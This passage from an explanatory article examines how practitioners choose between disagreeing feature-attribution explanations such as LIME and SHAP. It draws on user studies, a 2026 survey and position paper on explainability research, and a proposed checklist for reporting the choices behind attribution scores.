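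The danger comes from how people choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the times it was offered and Gradient times Input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value, 7.0% of the times it was offered. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned whether an explanation matched their intuition. Others said that LIME and SHAP are the methods to use for tabular data.

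Choosing between explanations by intuition is especially risky when the purpose is to find a model's faults. If the model relies on something absurd, the faithful explanation will look wrong, and an analyst who prefers the plausible one will discard the evidence of the fault.

The study doesn't measure how common disagreement is, because the researchers picked pairs that disagreed strongly. The paper's introduction and conclusion report that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements, but that figure covers only the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work, 12 of whom answered this way. The other two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was.

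*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the model by making agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. An analyst may then not have to choose between them. But two methods can agree on an answer that doesn't address the borrower's question, and the lender would have changed the model to get that agreement. A more direct solution is to decide whether the borrower needs a slope, a comparison with other applicants or advice on what to change, and then choose a method that computes it.

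### What researchers and practitioners report

A more recent survey suggests that people still have difficulty choosing and checking explanations. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc methods. Feature attribution was the most common kind. The 24 people (70.6%) who had used it named 16 different techniques.

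| Response | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose it because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| Had difficulty understanding results or explaining them to users | 44.1% |
| Said explanations helped significantly | 44.1% |
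| Said explanations helped moderately | 32.4% |

Only one respondent said that explanations had not helped at all. Such reports have some value, because someone who fixes a bug after looking at a SHAP plot has benefited even without a formal test of the plot. But eight of the 34 had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Kaur and colleagues' participants were confident too. Reported helpfulness is therefore evidence that users are satisfied, but only weak evidence that they make better decisions.

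The survey's sample was also small and not random. Each 44.1% represents 15 people, and even a random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 61%. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part. About 71% of respondents worked in academia and 18% in industry, so the results are weak evidence about banks or hospitals. The questions covered all post-hoc methods, not just LIME and SHAP.

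Moshkovitz and colleagues also examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the claims in each paper. By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% tested faithfulness and 11% included a user study.

The 11% is a rough figure. When the researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand, they disagreed with three. The count also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common and where Kaur and colleagues published theirs. In a smaller check of 2025 papers on computer vision and language, the share was nearly 20%. Feature attribution was the main subject of only about 18% of the 617 papers. Even allowing for a fair amount of error, new methods far outnumber tests on people.

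The position paper argues that researchers should prioritize defining what explanations are for and testing whether they serve that purpose. One objection is that existing methods may be so flawed that building a theory around them would be a waste. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that they want clear goals and tests for future methods, not just theorems about current ones. Another objection is that trying out new methods brings useful results sooner. They accept that this can happen, but think it also leads to wasted effort on dead ends.

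The most serious objection is that theory often follows practice. Deep learning worked long before anyone could explain why, and explanation methods might develop in the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in predictive accuracy, while explainability has none. The experiments on LIME and SHAP support this reply, since many benchmarks favour whichever method computes the quantity being tested. A measured improvement in people's decisions would be harder to dispute, although it would apply only to the task and the people tested. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest using studies of people's decisions to identify which automatic measures predict success at a given task, so that researchers don't need new participants for every method.

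### Reporting the choices behind a score

Some misreadings happen because the person who publishes a score doesn't say how they defined it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use feature attributions. It asks researchers to state the assumptions behind their scores, which the paper groups into five choices. Two of these, the path from a baseline to the input and the rule for passing credit back through a network's layers, matter for methods such as Integrated Gradients but not for LIME or KernelSHAP. The other three correspond to misreadings of LIME and SHAP:

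| Choice to report | Question it answers | Misreading it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | Assuming that a model uses a feature because its conditional score is not zero |
| Reference | Compared with what? | Taking the reasons for an above-average risk as the reasons for a rejection |
| Perturbation distribution | Which inputs count as nearby? | Taking a LIME coefficient from a wide neighbourhood as the effect of a small change |

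Reporting these choices would also help resolve some disagreements, such as when two analysts have compared the same borrower with different groups of applicants. Without that information, the reader may fall back on a favourite method, as Krishna and colleagues' participants did. Disclosure would let an auditor repeat the calculation with other background data, though it would not stop a lender from picking the data that makes its model look best.

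A checklist can't prevent every known misreading. Even if a paper fully reports its value function and background data, a reader could still take a positive SHAP score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. To prevent that, the paper would have to state explicitly what the score does not measure, or directly test the change the reader cares about. Full reporting also wouldn't turn a score into evidence about what causes loan defaults.

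It is also uncertain how much such a report would help people outside research. Kaur and colleagues gave data scientists a tutorial on the plots, and few could describe the score axis afterwards. A borrower is unlikely to understand "interventional value function, 100 background records" any better. The lender would have to explain the choice in a sentence such as "these factors made your predicted risk higher than that of recently accepted applicants", and then check that borrowers understand it.
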